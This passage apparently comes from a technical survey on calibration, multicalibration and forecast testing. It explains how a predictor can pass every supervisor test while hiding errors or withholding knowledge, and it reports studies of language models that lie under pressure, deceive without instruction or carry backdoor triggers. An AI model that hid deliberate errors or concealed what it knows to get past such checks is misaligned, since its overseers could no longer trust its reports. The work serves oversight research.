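They also show that the usual check on a classifier's confidence is equivalent to decision calibration for people who either accept an answer or say "I don't know", with a fixed loss for a wrong answer and a smaller one for abstaining. The check compares the probability of the top answer with how often the top answer is right. It may not be enough for someone who loses more from some wrong answers than from others.

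### One predictor for many purposes

The decision rules so far use only the forecast. A doctor usually has the patient's records too, and might do better with a simple rule of her own.

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, consider a model that predicts whether someone has an infectious disease. Letting a possibly infected person go for a walk is much less risky than letting them work in a nursing home, so the two decisions need different thresholds. Developers normally train a model for one loss function, but the best model for one balance of risks can differ from the best for another, even among simple linear models.

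An omnipredictor is a single predictor that can be used with any loss function in a family. For each loss function, a simple rule turns the predictor's forecasts into actions that do almost as well as those of the best rule for that loss function in a comparison class. The developer can train the predictor without knowing which loss function will be used.

The proof again moves between the real and simulated worlds. In *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, Dwork and colleagues divide it into two parts. First, if the predictor is calibrated, trusting it gives the same average loss in both worlds. Second, a rival rule c, which chooses an action c(x) from the patient's records, also gives the same average loss in both worlds if the predictor is multiaccurate on suitable groups. For a loss function ℓ, the difference between the rival's real and simulated losses is

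E[(y − p(x)) · (ℓ(1, c(x)) − ℓ(0, c(x)))].

The second factor depends only on the action, so the difference is zero if the average forecast matches the average outcome on each set of patients for whom the rival takes the same action. In the simulated world, nothing does better than trusting the forecasts, so the rival can't do better in the real world either.

So the doctor who also looks at the records gains nothing from her own rule, provided the test class includes the sets of patients that rule treats alike. If she also relies on something the records leave out, such as how the patient looks, no test on the recorded data covers her rule.

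The original theorem in *Omnipredictors* allows rivals that output any number, such as a dose. It assumes that the loss function doesn't change too steeply and is convex, which means that an intermediate dose never loses more than the corresponding average of the losses from a higher and a lower dose. Under these conditions, a predictor that is multicalibrated on a class of rivals competes with all of them, and with weighted sums of a few of them. To also compete with the best rival within each of several populations, the predictor has to be multicalibrated on every combination of a rival and a population.

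Some guarantees need fewer tests. To ensure that the predictor's squared error is no higher than that of an existing model M, Collina and colleagues use a single test. The difference between the two squared errors is

(M(x) − y)² − (p(x) − y)² = M(x)² − p(x)² − 2y(M(x) − p(x)),

and only the last term involves the outcome. A test that weights each case by M(x) − p(x) is therefore enough, and matching a hundred models takes a hundred tests.

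Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, show that two comparisons per group rule out one form of overconfidence. The first is multiaccuracy. The second weights each case in the group by its forecast, and requires

E[p(x)(y − p(x)) | x ∈ S] = 0.

This means that p(x)p*(x) and p(x)² have the same average on S. The average squared distance between p and p* on S then simplifies to

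E[(p* − p)² | x ∈ S] = E[p*² | x ∈ S] − E[p² | x ∈ S].

The left side can't be negative, so the average squared forecast is no larger than the average squared true probability. Since the forecasts and the true probabilities have equal means, the forecasts also vary no more than the true probabilities do. For example, if every patient in a group has a 50% chance of surviving, a predictor that passes both comparisons can't give half of them 0% and the other half 100%. The supervisor never observes p*, but she can use two averages that she can measure to put a lower bound on how much it varies.

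### How far a certificate reaches

We say a predictor has a certificate if it has passed every test in a class. The certificate also limits the predictor's errors on some untested sets.

Let the tests be functions c₁, …, cₖ that give each case a number between −1 and 1. The test for a group gives its members 1 and everyone else 0, and a test may also use the forecast. The certificate means that, for every test,

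| E[cᵢ(x)(y − p(x))] | ≤ ε.

Now take any set of cases T, and let 1_T(x) be 1 for cases in T and 0 for the rest. Suppose that some weighted sum of the tests, w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ, differs from 1_T by at most τ on average over all cases. Then

| E[1_T(x)(y − p(x))] | ≤ ε(|w₁| + … + |wₖ|) + τ.

This holds because 1_T equals the weighted sum plus a remainder. Each test contributes at most ε times the absolute value of its weight. The remainder contributes at most τ, because its absolute value averages at most τ and y − p(x) lies between −1 and 1.

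The left side averages the error on T over all cases, so we divide by T's share of the cases to get the average error within T. For example, suppose ε is 0.01 and the tested groups include medical questions and long medical questions. Short medical questions are the first group minus the second, so the weights are 1 and −1, τ is zero and the bound is 0.02. If short medical questions make up a quarter of all questions, the average error on them is at most 8 percentage points.

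The bound weakens quickly for sets that the tests only approximate. Suppose T contains 20% of all cases, and the closest tested group differs from T on 2% of all cases. The bound is then 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, which allows an average error of 15 points within T. If T contained only 2% of all cases, the same bound would allow 150 points, which rules nothing out because an error cannot exceed 100 points.

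Ye and Li prove a similar result for predictors corrected by repeated search, but their bound depends on the overall size of the weighted sum instead of the separate weights. They point out that even a simple search can cover a rich set of functions. For example, a weighted sum of k rules, each with one age cutoff such as "older than 60", can take a different value on each of k + 1 age ranges.

The guarantee for weighted sums of the tests may not extend to a set defined by applying a cutoff to such a sum. Suppose the tests include a score that counts how many of two features a question has, being medical and being long. Only long medical questions score 2. If the four kinds of question are equally common and topic and length are tested only separately, every weighted sum of the tests differs from the set's indicator (1 for long medical questions, 0 for all others) by at least 0.25 on average.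 That is the entire share of long medical questions, so the bound guarantees nothing about them.

The predictor can be badly wrong there. In the earlier example, with true rates of 90% for long medical and short legal questions and 10% for the others, a constant forecast of 50% passed every test. Suppose someone gains 1 point by relying on a right answer and loses 1 point by relying on a wrong one. Someone who trusts the forecast expects to gain nothing, whereas someone who relies only on long medical answers gains an average of 0.8 points per answer. *Omnipredictors* includes a general result of this kind, that multicalibration on a class of functions doesn't guarantee good performance compared with rules that apply cutoffs to those functions.

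### Passing every test while wrong on every case

The most extreme case is the earlier example from Dwork and colleagues, in which half of all patients are certain to survive, the other half are certain to die, and no efficient procedure can distinguish the two groups. A forecast of 1/2 for everyone passes every efficient test but is off by 50 percentage points for every patient.

To see why it passes, suppose some distinguisher A did have an advantage, and output 1 more often on real outcomes than on simulated ones. We could use A to guess outcomes:

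1. Toss a fair coin to get a proposed outcome b for case x, and run A on x and b.
2. If A outputs 1, guess b. If it outputs 0, guess the opposite.

The probability of guessing correctly is exactly 1/2 plus the distinguisher A's advantage. A distinguisher with an advantage of 0.03 would let us guess right 53% of the time. If no efficient procedure can guess right that often, no efficient distinguisher has an advantage of 0.03.

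Dwork and colleagues write that the forecast of 1/2 "captures the best computationally feasible understanding" of such a world, and that nobody with limited computation could use a better one. But their methods for building predictors also show that one can learn an incorrect model "that cannot be detected by efficient inspection".

A milder version can occur in an otherwise accurate predictor. In the earlier example, a corrected predictor gave long medical questions their true rate of 90%. Suppose a hidden attribute, which no available test approximates, splits these questions in half. The model correctly answers every question in one half and 80% of those in the other.

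| Long medical questions | True rate | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 100% | 90% | 10 points too low |
| Second half | 80% | 90% | 10 points too high |
| Together | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Every test in the supervisor's class gives the same result as before, apart from chance variation. She believes the average squared distance from p* is zero, but it is 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025.

The certificate still limits how bad the hidden part can be. This example is the worst possible for an even split, because accuracy on the first half can't exceed 100%. An uneven split can hide a worse failure, since the model could answer nine-tenths of the long medical questions correctly and get the rest wrong. In general, among cases with a calibrated forecast of v, at most a fraction 1 − v can be certain failures. That is one case in a hundred when the forecast is 99%, and half the cases when it is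 50%.

### What a stronger system could hide

These examples lead to an argument about supervising a system that can compute more than its supervisor can.

1. A certificate limits the bias only on sets that the supervisor tests, or that weighted sums of her tests closely approximate.
2. A system with more computing power can pick out a subset T that is not among these sets.
3. The system's errors on T can cancel against opposite errors on other cases in the same groups and level sets.
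4. If they do, every comparison that the supervisor makes comes out as it would for an accurate predictor.
5. Her certificate therefore gives her no information about the system's accuracy on T, beyond the limit on hidden failures that her averages imply.

The first premise follows from the bound above, which can't be improved by much. If the forecast is 1/2 everywhere and τ is the smallest value that any weighted sum achieves, then in some possible world the predictor passes every test exactly but has a bias of τ/2 on T, counted over all cases. For the long medical questions, τ = 1/4. If their true rates were 100% and 0% instead of 90% and 10%, the bias would be 50 points on a quarter of the cases, which is 1/8 over all cases, or τ/2.

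For the second premise, the cipher in the previous section shows that under standard cryptographic assumptions, some subsets are easy to identify with a secret key and infeasible to approximate without it. We can't infer from those assumptions whether a real system uses such a subset, or whether any subset the supervisor can't approximate matters for the decisions she cares about. A system that is better than its supervisor at medicine may still make mistakes that simple tests would find.

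The third premise requires the errors to balance within every tested group and at every forecast, so errors on T that fall mostly in one group will show up unless other errors in that group offset them. Approximate balance is enough because the supervisor accepts some tolerance, and if T is small enough, its errors may fit within that tolerance without any cancellation. A later section reports errors that cancel in a real language model.

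Keeping the tests secret would help against a system that does well only on a known list of groups. But if no test in the class approximates T, secrecy wouldn't help, because the supervisor would find nothing whichever tests she chose.

The conclusion is about what the certificate is evidence for. It gives the supervisor no reason to think that the system actually hides errors on T, since a system that is perfectly accurate on T would get the same certificate.

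### Accident and choice

Hidden errors can be accidental, because the predictor's training data left out some attribute or its method couldn't represent it. They can also be deliberate, if a person or system that knows the better forecast introduces errors on particular cases. A predictor with the same errors on the same cases passes the same tests whether or not the errors are deliberate.

Whether forecast errors cancel out in a group's average depends on how the group was chosen. Suppose every forecast is off by 10 percentage points, and whether it is too high or too low is in effect a separate coin toss for each case. If someone picks 10,000 cases without regard to these errors, the average error will typically be about 0.1 points. But someone who can tell which forecasts are too high can pick 10,000 of those, and the average error will be 10 points.

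Accidental errors often follow a pattern, but they are as likely to affect trivial questions as important ones unless something links the pattern to importance. A supervisor who keeps adding new kinds of test has some chance of finding them. Someone who places errors deliberately may concentrate them on the cases where they do the most damage, and can take new tests into account.

Calibration tests use only forecasts and outcomes, so they can't distinguish the two. A supervisor who needs to know which one she is dealing with has to look for evidence about how the system produces its forecasts, or about what it knows but doesn't report. The next section discusses this evidence.

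### Can errors that nobody detects affect decisions?

One might argue that errors outside the test class are harmless. If the supervisor can't recognize T, none of her decisions treats T differently, so errors on T can't lead her to a worse decision than she could otherwise have made.

The omniprediction argument applies as long as new cases come from the same distribution as the tested ones. It proves that if the test class includes the sets on which a rule takes each action, the rule's average payoff is what the forecasts imply. The supervisor gets the payoff she expected, and no rule in her class would have done better.

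Suppose the supervisor gains 3 by relying on a right answer to a long medical question and loses 17 by relying on a wrong one. She breaks even when 85% of the answers are right. Because the forecast is 90%, she relies on every answer and gains 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 17 = 1 on average. She gains 3 per answer in the first half and loses an average of 1 per answer in the second, which averages to the 1 she expected. Someone who could see the hidden attribute would rely only on the first half and gain an average of 1.5 per question across both halves. The supervisor misses the extra 0.5, but no rule available to her would have captured it.

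### When the mix of cases changes

The reply can also hold under some changes in the mix of cases. Suppose some kinds of case become more common but p*(x) stays the same for each case, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a hospital might start using its predictor at a clinic with older patients.

Ye and Li describe which changes a certificate covers. Take a test h that is never negative, and suppose that the new mix contains each kind of case in proportion to h(x) times its old frequency. The average error in the new mix is then

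| E[h(x)(y − p(x))] | / E[h(x)] ≤ α / E[h(x)],

where the averages are over the old mix and α is the tolerance on the test. If the clinic sees only patients over eighty, who make up 5% of the hospital's patients, h is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. With α = 0.002, the average error at the clinic is at most 0.002/0.05 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A milder change costs less. If half of the hospital's patients are over sixty, and the new mix halves the relative frequency of everyone else, E[h(x)] is 0.75 and the bound is only a third larger than α.

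The standard way to handle covariate shift is to reweight the old records to resemble the new population, which requires some data from that population. A single certificate covers every shift in the class, including shifts nobody had in mind when running the tests. Kim and others established this property in 2022 and called it universal adaptability. *HappyMap* (2023) explains that multiaccuracy is enough to guarantee it for an average outcome, and extends the approach to predictions and their uncertainty. *Multi-CATE* (2024) applies it to estimates of how much a treatment helps different kinds of patients. Ye and Li report that in earlier studies, multicalibrated predictions did as well as standard reweighting under such shifts, and often better.

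If h only approximates the change in the mix, a larger average mismatch increases the bound, much as a larger τ increases the bound for a set T. The tests must include each shift combined with each group for the predictor to stay multicalibrated in the new population, and not just right on average. If p*(x) itself changes, perhaps because a new treatment improves survival, the old certificate no longer applies.

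### When someone else chooses the cases

If someone who can see the hidden attribute chooses the questions, the new mix of questions is proportional to membership in T. No available test approximates membership in T, so passing the tests gives no useful bound on the average error.

Suppose this person sends the supervisor only long medical questions from the second half. The forecast is still 90%, so she relies on every answer, but only 80% are right. Her average earnings per question fall from 1 to 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 17 = −1. If a fraction t of the questions comes from the second half, she earns 3 − 4t per question on average, so she loses on average once t exceeds 75%.

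This problem is similar to adverse selection in insurance, where people who know they are at higher risk are more likely to buy a policy. Here, a user who profits from the supervisor's mistakes could choose the cases, and so could the system itself if it has some control over which tasks it receives or when it acts on its own forecasts. Accidental errors also become dangerous, because someone who discovers them can exploit them just as well as deliberate ones.

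Repeatedly exploiting the errors can expose them. If the supervisor learns the outcomes of 100 questions from the second half, she should find about 80 right answers. If the true rate were 90%, a result that low or lower would occur only about once in 500 tries, so an ordinary calibration test on recent questions would alert her that something has changed. She could then stop relying on long medical answers until she found out more, even without knowing what the hidden attribute was.

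This protection depends on the supervisor getting correct labels promptly and being able to absorb the losses while she collects them. If outcomes take years to arrive, or she can't tell wrong answers from right ones, the warning comes late or not at all. The tests also don't protect her against someone who needs only one mistake, because a single wrong answer is consistent with a 90% forecast that it was right.

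## Can a forecaster pass while knowing nothing, or while hiding what it knows?

A forecaster can pass calibration tests on any sequence of weather without knowing any meteorology, and one that knows exactly when it will rain can pass the same tests while revealing little of that knowledge. The guarantees in the previous section hold in both cases because they depend only on forecasts and outcomes. But a supervisor needs other evidence to tell whether a forecaster is an expert or whether it is telling her everything it knows.

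### Calibrated on any sequence

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of rain each morning, and an opponent who wants to make the forecaster look bad chooses the weather. If the opponent can predict each forecast, they can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster that can choose its forecasts at random can bring its calibration error as close to zero as it likes over a long enough run. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and all the earlier forecasts, but has to choose today's weather before seeing today's random draw.

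In a later review, *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) give a short proof that treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster who tries to keep the calibration error low and an opponent who tries to raise it.

1. Suppose the opponent has to go first and announce the probability with which it will choose each possible sequence of weather.
2. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain on each day, given the weather so far, and round it to the nearest value on a fine grid. These forecasts are correct apart from rounding, so over a long run the expected calibration error is small.
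3. According to the minimax theorem, it doesn't matter who goes first in a game of this kind, as long as both players can randomize. So there is also a single random method of forecasting that keeps the expected error small against every opponent.

A forecaster who knows nothing can still pass when the forecasts are tested on subsets of days. In the review's example, the weather repeats two dry days and then two wet ones. A constant forecast of 50% is right on average over all days, over odd days and over even days, although it always rains after two dry days. A supervisor could add a test for days that follow two dry days, and then tests for other patterns. But the review reports a 2003 theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra, which implies that a single randomized method can pass every test of this kind that a computer program could carry out. The theorem guarantees only that, at some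 distant date, the past forecasts will fit the past weather, not that the next forecasts will be right.

### Any test that the truth would pass

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to any test that looks at a finite record of forecasts and outcomes and passes or fails the forecaster. The only requirement is that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with high probability, say 95%, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also pass with a probability of at least 95% on every sequence of outcomes.

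The proof again lets the opponent go first. Once the opponent has announced how it will choose the weather, the forecaster can announce the true probabilities, which pass the test 95% of the time. The minimax theorem then gives a randomized forecasting method that passes as often without hearing the opponent's plan. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the supervisor picks it at random from a list of such tests, because picking at random from the list is itself a test that the true probabilities would pass.

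One day's weather can't show whether a forecast of 30% was right. A longer record can refute a particular wrong theory, but an ignorant forecaster isn't tied to one theory and can randomize its forecasts so that no sequence of outcomes is likely to refute them.

### A forecaster that plays against an imaginary bettor

The minimax proof doesn't say what the random method is. Collina and colleagues describe one that works for any finite list of tests like those in outcome indistinguishability. Each test a gives every day a weight between −1 and 1, based on the recorded data x and the forecast p, and its gain for the day is

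a(x, p) · (y − p).

For example, a test might give a weight of 1 to Mondays with a 70% forecast of rain, and 0 to all other days. Its total gain is positive if it rains on more than 70% of those Mondays. A second test, with a weight of −1 on the same days, has a positive total gain if it rains on fewer than 70% of them.

The forecaster imagines a bettor who gains whenever the tests do, and plays to keep the bettor from winning. Each day has four steps.

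1. The bettor divides a stake of 1 among the tests, putting more on those with the largest gains so far.
2. For each forecast p that it could announce, the forecaster works out W(p), the average weight of the tests when each counts in proportion to its stake. If W(p) is positive, the bettor gains from rain at that forecast. If it is negative, the bettor gains from a dry day.
3. If W(0) is zero or negative, the forecaster announces 0%. If W(1) is zero or positive, it announces 100%. Otherwise W changes from positive to negative somewhere between two neighboring forecasts, and the forecaster picks one of the two at random, with probabilities that make the average of W zero.
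4. The forecaster observes the weather and updates each test's gains.

Suppose the forecasts are whole percentages, and W is 0.5 at 60% and −0.5 at 61%, so the bettor bets that 60% is too low and 61% is too high. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between the two. If it rains, the bettor gains 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 at 60% or loses 0.5 × 0.39 = 0.195 at 61%, for an average gain of 0.0025. If it stays dry, the bettor loses 0.30 at 60% or gains 0.305 at 61%, again averaging a gain of 0.0025. A finer grid of forecasts brings this average as close to zero as we like.

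There are standard methods for dividing the stake, called no-regret algorithms, under which the bettor's average gain over T days falls short of the best single test's by at most about √(log(number of tests)/T). The bettor's expected gain is about zero, so no test can have gained much more than this:

largest violation ≤ √(log(number of tests)/T).

Over 10,000 days, the bound is 0.026 for 1,000 tests and 0.037 for a million tests, leaving out constants. Over a hundred times as many days, both bounds are ten times smaller.

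To pass, the forecaster needs only the list of tests, the day's data and the past outcomes. It still learns the patterns that the tests can detect. For example, if the tests include days that follow a wet day, its forecasts will come to match the frequency of rain on those days. But a supervisor who sees it pass can't infer that it knows about any other patterns.

### Can a supervisor screen out ignorant forecasters?

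Researchers have looked for ways around Sandroni's theorem by dropping one of its assumptions, but few of these workarounds would help a supervisor much in practice.

One approach is to limit which theories of the weather are allowed. The minimax argument lets the opponent choose at random among theories, so it can fail if a mixture of two allowed theories is not itself allowed. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Al-Najjar and others for processes that a forecaster can eventually learn well enough to predict long-run frequencies. The forecaster has to name a date by which it will have learned enough, and only a forecaster that knows the process can pass. However, the supervisor has to know in advance that the real process is of this kind. If she is wrong, she may fail a forecaster whose probabilities are correct. She might have grounds to assume this about the weather, but it is hard to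 see what grounds she would have for a language model's answers to a changing mix of questions.

Another approach is to ask what the forecaster would have said if the past had been different. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show that ignorant forecasters can't pass some tests, but that these tests have to use predictions for data that nobody observed. A supervisor who can query a model can obtain such predictions. But the known tests may take an extremely long time to fail an ignorant forecaster, and the supervisor can't say in advance how long.

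A third approach limits the forecaster's computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, show that for any limit on a forecaster's running time, there is a somewhat slower test that no forecaster within the limit can pass on every sequence. For a single forecaster, the test computes a sequence in which each day's weather is an outcome the forecaster considered at most 50% likely. After ten such days, the forecaster has given the sequence a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. If the sequence occurs, the test fails any forecaster who gave it a tiny probability. Someone with the true probabilities would rarely fail, because a sequence with a tiny true probability rarely occurs. But running the test takes more computation than forecasting does, so it doesn't help a supervisor who is weaker than the forecaster.

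Their second test takes little computation. It reads the record of wet and dry days as a number followed by a proposed list of its prime factors, such as 8,051 followed by 83 and 97. It fails a forecaster only if the factors are correct and the forecaster, having seen the number, gave them a probability below ε.

A forecaster with the true probabilities fails with probability less than ε, because it fails only when an event with a true chance below ε happens. An ignorant forecaster has to pass on every sequence, including those in which the right factors always follow the number, so it must give the right factors of every number a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor a large number in about 1/ε tries by drawing sequences from the forecasts and checking them. Fortnow and Vohra consider it unlikely that a fast method for factoring exists, and many encryption schemes depend on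 there being none. Only a forecaster that can solve every problem in PSPACE can pass a more elaborate test on every sequence.

These tests give a supervisor little protection in practice, because the factoring test passes every forecaster unless the weather encodes a number and its factors, which real weather almost never does. Multicalibration tests don't have this kind of built-in difficulty, since the betting method passes them with little more work than it takes to run every test at every possible forecast. In their review, Foster and Vohra also say that we should be skeptical about how reliable the forecasts are when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test, which is awkward for anyone supervising a more capable system.

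Comparing two forecasters is more practical. The review reports a result by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that expert within a fixed time. The test compares how probable the actual record was under each expert's forecasts. Suppose that over 20 days, one expert gives the actual outcome a 90% probability on 18 days and 10% on the other two, while the other expert always says 50%. The record is then about 1,600 times more probable under the first expert's forecasts than under the second's.

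Feinberg and Stewart proposed checking each expert's calibration separately for each forecast that the other expert makes. If it rains on 90% of the days when the first expert says 90%, a second expert who says 50% on those days fails. A supervisor can run this as a multicalibration test, with groups defined by another model's forecasts. The test's main limitation is that she needs a second forecaster who knows something the first doesn't. If neither expert knows the process, both can produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test.

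### Passing while revealing little

Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert who knows the true probabilities and wants to influence the person receiving the forecasts. In their example, each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 80%, so the true chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. They compare three forecasters over ten days.

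| Forecaster | Forecasts | Rainy days at the higher forecast | Rainy days at the lower forecast | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 80% or 20% | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Yes |
| Coarse | 60% or 40% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Yes |
| Extreme | 100% or 0% | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | No |

The coarse forecaster can produce these forecasts by blurring the true ones. When the true chance is 80%, it forecasts 60% two-thirds of the time and 40% otherwise. When the true chance is 20%, it does the reverse. On days when it forecasts 60%, the average chance of rain is then ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.6.

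Jain and Perchet prove in general that an expert can pass a calibration test while hiding what it knows. In the long run, the test allows exactly the patterns of forecasts that the expert can produce by averaging truthful ones. The expert can therefore be as vague as it likes, but it can't claim more precision than its knowledge supports.

An analyst can profit from this vagueness. Suppose the analyst earns a commission whenever an investor buys an asset. The asset has an 80% chance of rising on half of all days and a 20% chance on the other half. An investor who buys gains 2 if the asset rises and loses 3 if it doesn't, so the investor buys when the forecast is at least 60%. If the analyst is truthful, the investor buys on half of the days and gains an average of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 per purchase, or 0.5 per day.

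Now suppose the analyst says 60% on all the good days and also on half of the bad ones. The asset rises on 60% of the days with this forecast, because two-thirds of them are good, so the forecast is calibrated. The investor buys on 75% of days instead of 50%, and earns an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. The analyst's commissions rise by half, and the investor no longer gains anything from the analyst's knowledge. The guarantee for calibrated forecasts still holds, because no other way of using these forecasts would earn the investor more.

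An analyst who didn't know the chances could also stay calibrated, but would have less influence. Jain and Perchet show that, for one common type of random process, such an analyst can guarantee earning roughly as much as by announcing the overall average every day. Here the average is 50%, so the investor would never buy. An investor who ignored calibration and favored whichever action had paid best so far wouldn't be safer. Against many such learning rules, an analyst who knows the chances can do at least as well as against an investor who checks calibration, and sometimes better.

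Multicalibration limits this strategy if the tests can separate the days that the expert merges. In the weather example, it rains on 80% of the days that follow a wet day, so the 60% and 40% forecasts fail a test on those days. The investor cannot run such a test without data that distinguish the good days from the bad ones.

### Concealment and ignorance leave the same record

Suppose a language model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and can identify exactly which are right, but states 90% confidence in every answer. A second model gives the same answers with the same stated confidence but can't tell which are right. Their records contain the same questions, forecasts and outcomes, so any calculation on the records gives the same result for both. Both models pass if about 90% of the answers are right in every subset that the supervisor's tests can pick out. Likewise, in the earlier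 half-and-half example, a predictor able to identify every patient's outcome in advance could assign 50% to everyone and pass every efficient test.

Squared error doesn't distinguish the two models either. Both score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the supervisor again can't tell from this score whether a lower one was possible.

A finer test can show that a better forecast was available, but not whether either model knew it. Suppose the supervisor discovers that half of the answers cite a source, and that 99% of those are right, compared with 81% of the rest. Both models now fail, because they forecast 90% for every answer. Their later behavior might help her distinguish them. The model that knew better could correct its forecasts at once, even for kinds of question whose outcomes nobody has released yet, while the other would have to learn from more data. But a model hiding its knowledge could also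 improve slowly.

To tell concealment from ignorance, the supervisor needs evidence about what the model believes. Calibration tests don't provide it, because they compare the model's reports with outcomes, while honesty depends on whether those reports match its beliefs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that frontier AI systems now hallucinate fewer false statements, but that researchers have documented separate incidents of strategic dishonesty.

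### Measuring honesty in language models

Some measures of honesty use only a model's behavior, without referring to its beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) scores 14 models this way for "epistemic honesty" on 3,000 items. Claude models took the top four places. The paper also found that models with similar overall scores may differ in when they choose to answer and how confident they are. Such a score is useful for finding models that overstate what they know. But two models that behave identically get the same score, even if one of them is hiding something.

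*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples has a factual proposition with a known answer, a prompt that pressures the model to say something false about it, and neutral prompts that ask for the same fact.

1. Give the model the pressure prompt and record what it states.
2. Ask about the fact three times without pressure, with two more indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no one. If the answers agree, count them as the model's belief. If they don't, record that it has no belief.
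3. Compare the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the known answer to measure accuracy.

Another language model identified the answer in each response. On 150 examples that people also labeled, its labels matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, which are now well out of date. Ten leading ones lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), but honesty fell (−0.60). A supervisor therefore can't assume that a model that knows more will be more honest.

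The benchmark would not detect the analyst in the earlier example, because it counts only explicit falsehoods, not withheld information. It also treats a model's answer without pressure as its belief, so a false answer that the model gave both with and without pressure would be counted as an honest mistake.

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models how likely each of their own answers was to be correct (reported belief) and how firmly they could defend it if challenged (commitment). A sincere speaker would usually give similar answers to both questions. The authors tested three open-weight models on three sets of scenarios, instructing them to answer correctly or incorrectly, and plainly or persuasively. Another language model read the reasoning and the answers and flagged the deceptive ones.

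Some models gave deceptive answers without being told to say anything false. On DeceptionBench, whose scenarios involve conflicting motives and outside pressure, the monitor flagged 47% of Qwen3-32B's answers under a neutral prompt, 57% of GLM-4.7-Flash's and 11% of GPT-OSS-20B's. When models gave deceptive answers, they tended to report more commitment than belief. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers, human readers said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

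Low reported belief was a good sign of deception. Asad and colleagues scored detection by the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen non-deceptive one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores reached 0.99 when models were instructed to deceive and 0.89 when they deceived without such instructions. These models gave misleading answers but reported their doubts when asked. The method is weaker against models that don't report them. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained a harmless trigger, such as a morning timestamp, and some of these models reported high belief in their false answers.

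A supervisor can also compare a model's actions with its stated probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and then, in a separate conversation, asked them to choose an action for the same patient. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the disease, then among patients with the same stated probability, the model's action should not help predict who is ill.

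Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, but chooses treatment for only 100 of them. If 45 of the treated patients and 15 of the others have the disease, the forecast is perfectly calibrated, because 60 of the 200 are ill. But the treatment decisions separate the ill from the healthy better than the forecast does, so the model must have information that its forecast leaves out. The paper describes such models as ones that "know more than they say". This test doesn't require knowing how the model values the possible results, provided those values depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill.

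In four medical settings, Yamin and colleagues found that the models' actions contained information missing from their stated probabilities, although the differences were small for the strongest models. This doesn't show that the models hid anything on purpose, since a model may be bad at expressing its information as a number. Passing the test doesn't show that a model is truthful either. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model that reported random numbers and acted at random would also pass, so they add a second test that requires actions to shift consistently as the stated probability rises. A model with more information than its vague forecasts convey could still pass both tests by consistently acting on those forecasts alone.

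Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for its beliefs there. For example, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. Yamin and colleagues note that many such methods need labeled examples, which bring in outside information and make it harder to interpret the results as the model's own beliefs. Needing labels is also a problem for a supervisor who can't tell true answers from false ones.

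### Estimators that use everything they are told

We could more easily tell whether a forecast leaves something out if we knew exactly what the forecaster knew. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which we do. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical program G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a list of arguments Π about it, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π) based on those arguments. The arguments don't have to prove the value of Y.

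In their example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information about the digits, a reasonable estimate is 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. A proof that the first digit is 5 should change the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 should bring it back to 90. Once the estimator has proofs of all twenty digits, it should give the exact answer, 78.

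They propose that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, because if it could, it should already have corrected them. They try to make this principle precise in two ways, which they call subjective and objective.

In the subjective version, the estimator itself must expect its errors to be zero. One requirement, iterated estimation, is that for any smaller list of arguments Π′ taken from Π,

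G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Before the estimator sees the proof about the first digit, its best guess at its later estimate should be its present estimate, 90. It must also expect its error to be uncorrelated with its estimates of other quantities based on arguments it already has. This second requirement is called error orthogonality.

Both requirements are hard to use. An estimator might satisfy them by recognizing questions about its own estimates and giving the required answer as a special case. They also provide little guidance on how the estimator should handle simple expressions, because they always involve an estimate of its own output.

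The objective version replaces the estimator's expectations with averages over a known distribution of expressions. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X, some quantity that we can compute easily from the expression, if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0.

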